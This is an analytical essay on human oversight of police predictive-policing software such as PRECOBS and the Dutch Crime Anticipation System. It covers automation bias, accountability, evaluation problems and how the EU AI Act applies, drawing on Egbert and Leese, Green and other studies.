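The police need to be able to explain their decisions. In *Algorithm*, a 2025 book chapter, Leese argues that opaque software undermines their ability to do so. A person with enough time could check how a simple algorithm reached a result. But in most cases people have to take the output on trust, and with self-learning systems even the programmers may be unable to retrace how the system produced it.

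Adding a person at the end does not necessarily solve this problem. Egbert and Leese point out that the user of such a system often just chooses from finished outputs. The choice may be as good as one made by weighing the evidence directly, but the user is much less able to explain it. PRECOBS operators are better able than most to explain their choices, because they can look up the burglary and the triggers behind each alert.

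Operators also see one alert at a time, which makes some kinds of bias hard to notice. Home burglary data are fairly complete because victims need a police report for their insurance, but police mostly record drug dealing where they look for it. Software trained on those drug records would send officers back to the same streets, where they would find more dealing and appear to confirm the forecast. An operator could check every record behind such a forecast and find them all accurate, because the error would be in the cases that nobody recorded.

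Other harms happen after the operator has finished. Patrol officers told Egbert and Leese that they spent longer in risk areas and checked more people who seemed out of place. Interviewees openly said they treated people who looked Eastern European or drove cars with Eastern European number plates as potential burglars by default. Egbert and Leese say there is no empirical evidence that Eastern European offenders commit a disproportionate share of burglaries. An operator can confirm that a professional probably broke into a flat, but has no say in whom the patrol stops outside it. For this problem, the recommendation about patrol officers' awareness matters more than the one about human decisions.

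### Reassuring the public

Human review can also help the police defend the software in public. In *Keeping the machine in check*, the abstract of a 2018 conference paper, Leese identifies four ways police responded to worries about prediction software. They pointed to human oversight, strengthened human reasoning against the machine, cited data quality and data protection, and presented the software as part of longer developments in police work. Leese argues that these responses make the software easier to accept and allow police and politicians to present it as morally legitimate.

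A police department can check its alerts carefully and also mention the checks whenever a journalist asks. But people outside the department cannot easily tell a careful check from a careless one, so either may reassure them.

Experiments on explanations suggest that this risk is real. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) found that citizens trusted police recommendations more when they came with an explanation of any kind. The experiments did not test human review, but citizens probably know even less about how well an operator checks an alert. People do seem to want somebody to check. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes a workshop where police and other stakeholders rated only three of 13 police uses of AI above medium risk, and consistently preferred tools that inform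 human judgment to tools that might displace it.

Green (2021) makes a much harsher version of the argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the protection these policies promise, so the policies make flawed algorithms look safe and shift the blame for failures from the leaders who bought the software to the staff who operate it.

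In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief all blamed the people who handled the investigation, although the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks most of the responsibility lay with the chief and the companies. PRECOBS operators had noticed a milder form of the same problem when they worried about being blamed if they rejected an alert.

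Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to win public approval. Leese's texts support part of this. The 2025 chapter calls for internal policies and proper oversight, and the book endorses the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson's recommendation that police test a technology and be able to defend its inputs and outputs. But Leese does not ask departments to show that their operators improve the forecasts. Green's requirement seems reasonable, since a department that cites human review as a safeguard should have some idea of whether it works.

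### Whether people catch the software's mistakes

Much of Green's case rests on studies in which people checked algorithms badly. Police in London judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode algorithms, typically by detaining defendants the algorithms had recommended for release. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

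Newer evidence is somewhat more favorable to human judgment. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, reports that judges often override the advice. In one study, judges followed a pretrial risk tool 70% of the time, and another found that some judges did better than the algorithm. The evidence is still weak. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, cited in the review, found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

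The main problem among police may be that officers follow advice they already agree with. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested a mock algorithm on 124 police officers, who trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations made no difference. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2024) likewise found that law enforcement staff mostly used an application's predictions to confirm what they already knew.

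An officer like this may well reject a bad alert that looks wrong but will probably accept one that fits a prejudice. The right to override that Leese describes helps only in the first case, because an officer who agrees with the software has no reason to override it.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, found no automation bias in three experiments. In the second, 904 citizens followed the advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, but the 1,345 Dutch civil servants in the third did not. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system, and the researchers suggest that the scandal made them more careful. If so, the effect may fade as people forget it.

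Better explanations have not helped much so far. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), explanations made 12 retired Dutch police officers trust a predictive policing system more without improving their decisions. A more promising idea, which Green mentions, is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. PRECOBS operators could do this easily by marking the burglaries they find suspicious before they run the software. In the Stuttgart and Karlsruhe trial, they could often predict its alerts already.

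PRECOBS is also easier for people to oversee than the systems Green discusses. Green points out that agencies usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to correct it. With PRECOBS, a capable officer could do the analysis by hand and phone a colleague for facts the software lacked. These are good reasons to expect useful oversight, but they do not show that it happened.

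### Dutch analysts who replaced the forecasts

People can take control of a forecast and still leave the police less able to explain what they did. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, published in 2022, draws on 31 months of fieldwork with the Dutch police, who had built their own software, the Crime Anticipation System. The software used three years of crime records and 47 variables, such as average house price and time since the last burglary, to predict where and when crimes were likely. Intelligence officers had to turn its maps into advice for police managers.

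At one station, these officers began by copying out every forecast, which meant selecting a time slot from a menu 168 times for each weekly overview. The managers found the lists too long and vague. The officers then asked the data scientists why the software flagged particular areas. The three most important variables for each forecast would have satisfied them, but they got a list of all the variables. When they reported that the software was predicting car burglaries in areas closed to cars, a data scientist insisted that the place was a parking area.

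The intelligence officers began editing the software's forecasts. They cut an average of 28 time slots to five and 56 locations to two, and added local details and sometimes possible suspects. During this period the station won a national award for a 47% fall in burglaries, and its managers gave the algorithm much of the credit. Eventually the officers analyzed police reports themselves in Excel and relied mainly on that analysis, which they could explain. They looked at the software's forecasts mostly for confirmation. They kept this from the managers, who usually followed their advice without asking where it came from.

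This went very well by the standard of Leese's fourth recommendation, because the analysts questioned the software and overrode it freely. But a manager who had to explain a patrol in court might have cited a forecast that the analysts had thrown out. Leese's wider concern with accountability therefore requires both a right to override and a record of what the analyst changed and why, which the person answering for the patrol can read. Some American agencies already require a written reason for overrides. As with the four-eyes rule, a police department should require one for acceptances too.

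### What evaluations of PRECOBS can establish

It would be useful to know whether operators improve the forecasts. Most evaluations addressed the more basic question of whether the software reduced burglary, and even that was hard to determine.

Departments told Egbert and Leese that burglaries had fallen by 10%, 30% or 40%. But burglary was falling in much of Germany and Switzerland after about 2014 or 2015, including in places without predictive policing software. Departments had also increased patrols and sent officers door to door with advice on locks.

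A single alert is no easier to judge, because the police see no burglary whether they prevented one or the alert was false. One officer added that the burglar might have fallen ill.

One senior officer thought that events in the autumn of 2015 had shown PRECOBS's alerts to be accurate. The forces that usually patrolled the risk areas were away helping with the arrival of refugees, and the officer recalled that all the predicted burglaries happened. Egbert and Leese treat this as an anecdote. The later experiment in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe supports their caution, since another burglary followed only about a third of the automatic alerts withheld from patrols.

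Suppose the same rate applied to 100 alerts that patrols did act on. About 67 of the areas would have stayed quiet without a patrol. If the patrols prevented every burglary in the other 33, all 100 would be quiet, and nobody could tell which 33 had needed a patrol. An experiment can estimate how many burglaries the patrols prevented, but it can't identify which ones. A department can use that estimate to justify buying the software. To justify a single patrol to a resident, it can only show that it had good reasons at the time, so it matters whether the operator wrote them down.

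Some police forces changed what they counted as success. In North Rhine-Westphalia, only one of the six criteria for evaluating SKALA, the state's own software, concerned the number of burglaries and how many the police solved. The others included whether the software had produced its risk estimates and whether departments had built them into their daily work. Baden-Württemberg stopped using PRECOBS in 2019 after two rounds of evaluation. Critics there said burglary had fallen too far for anyone to judge the quality of the forecasts.

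None of this shows whether the operators judged the alerts well. A fair test would compare the alerts they rejected with accepted alerts randomly withheld from the patrols, because neither group would get extra patrols. Operators rejected only 36 alerts in the second trial, so the test would probably need to run longer or in more places.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some police systems, but probably not of software like PRECOBS. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Other AI that police use to assess a person's risk of offending counts as high-risk. Its makers must design it so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias and override its output, which is close to what Leese recommends.

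The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU postponed them, including for law enforcement, in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new date as 2 December 2027 in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Out-Law's *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists human oversight among the duties.

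Both the ban and the high-risk category refer to predictions about a person. A PRECOBS alert is about an area, so neither seems to cover it, although either could if a department combined the alert with data on individuals. The original PRECOBS may not count as AI under the Act, because the preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

An older EU directive already restricts fully automated decisions about individuals by law enforcement agencies. Green objects that almost any human involvement satisfies such rules, including an operator who approves everything.

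Switzerland is outside the EU, so the AI Act does not directly bind its cantonal police. Whether the Swiss departments in the book keep an operator depends on Swiss law and their own policy.

### Whether the findings apply to learning systems

Egbert and Leese consider opacity a fairly minor problem in software with fixed rules and little data, but expect it to worsen quickly as data and methods become more complex. They still say that their recommendations apply equally to future tools. This is plausible because they concern what police ought to do, but it is less clear that operators could check a learning system as well as they could check PRECOBS.

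PRECOBS was changing during the research. In 2019 the manufacturer rolled out a new version that can use weather and sociodemographic data, analyse the text of reports and cover more types of crime. It also has an early warning function that monitors chosen places, objects, people or events and triggers alerts without anyone starting an analysis. The software now does more before an analyst becomes involved, although people still set the thresholds and the book does not say that these alerts reach patrols unchecked.

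The Dutch case suggests how hard the analyst's job can become, even with a model that was not especially complicated. The model used logistic regression, which gives each variable a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability. The researchers describe it as opaque in practice even to the data scientists. But the data scientists could in principle have listed the variables that contributed most to each forecast, so some of the opacity probably came from how the police divided the work. A department could fix that part of the problem without changing the model, but it would have a much harder time with a system whose own programmers cannot retrace its results.

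Better predictions would also weaken the case for overriding them. If a model outperformed experienced analysts over thousands of burglaries, a gut feeling would be a poor reason to reject its forecast. Human review would make most sense where the analyst had a strong reason to override the model because they knew something it did not, such as that the police had arrested the burglar that morning.

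Leese demands that tools always remain comprehensible. Applied strictly, this would rule out many machine-learning systems, even if a person approved every forecast. The 2025 chapter is less strict, calling for careful implementation and suitable institutions around the algorithm. It does not address what a department should do if an opaque model predicts burglaries better than one its officers can explain.
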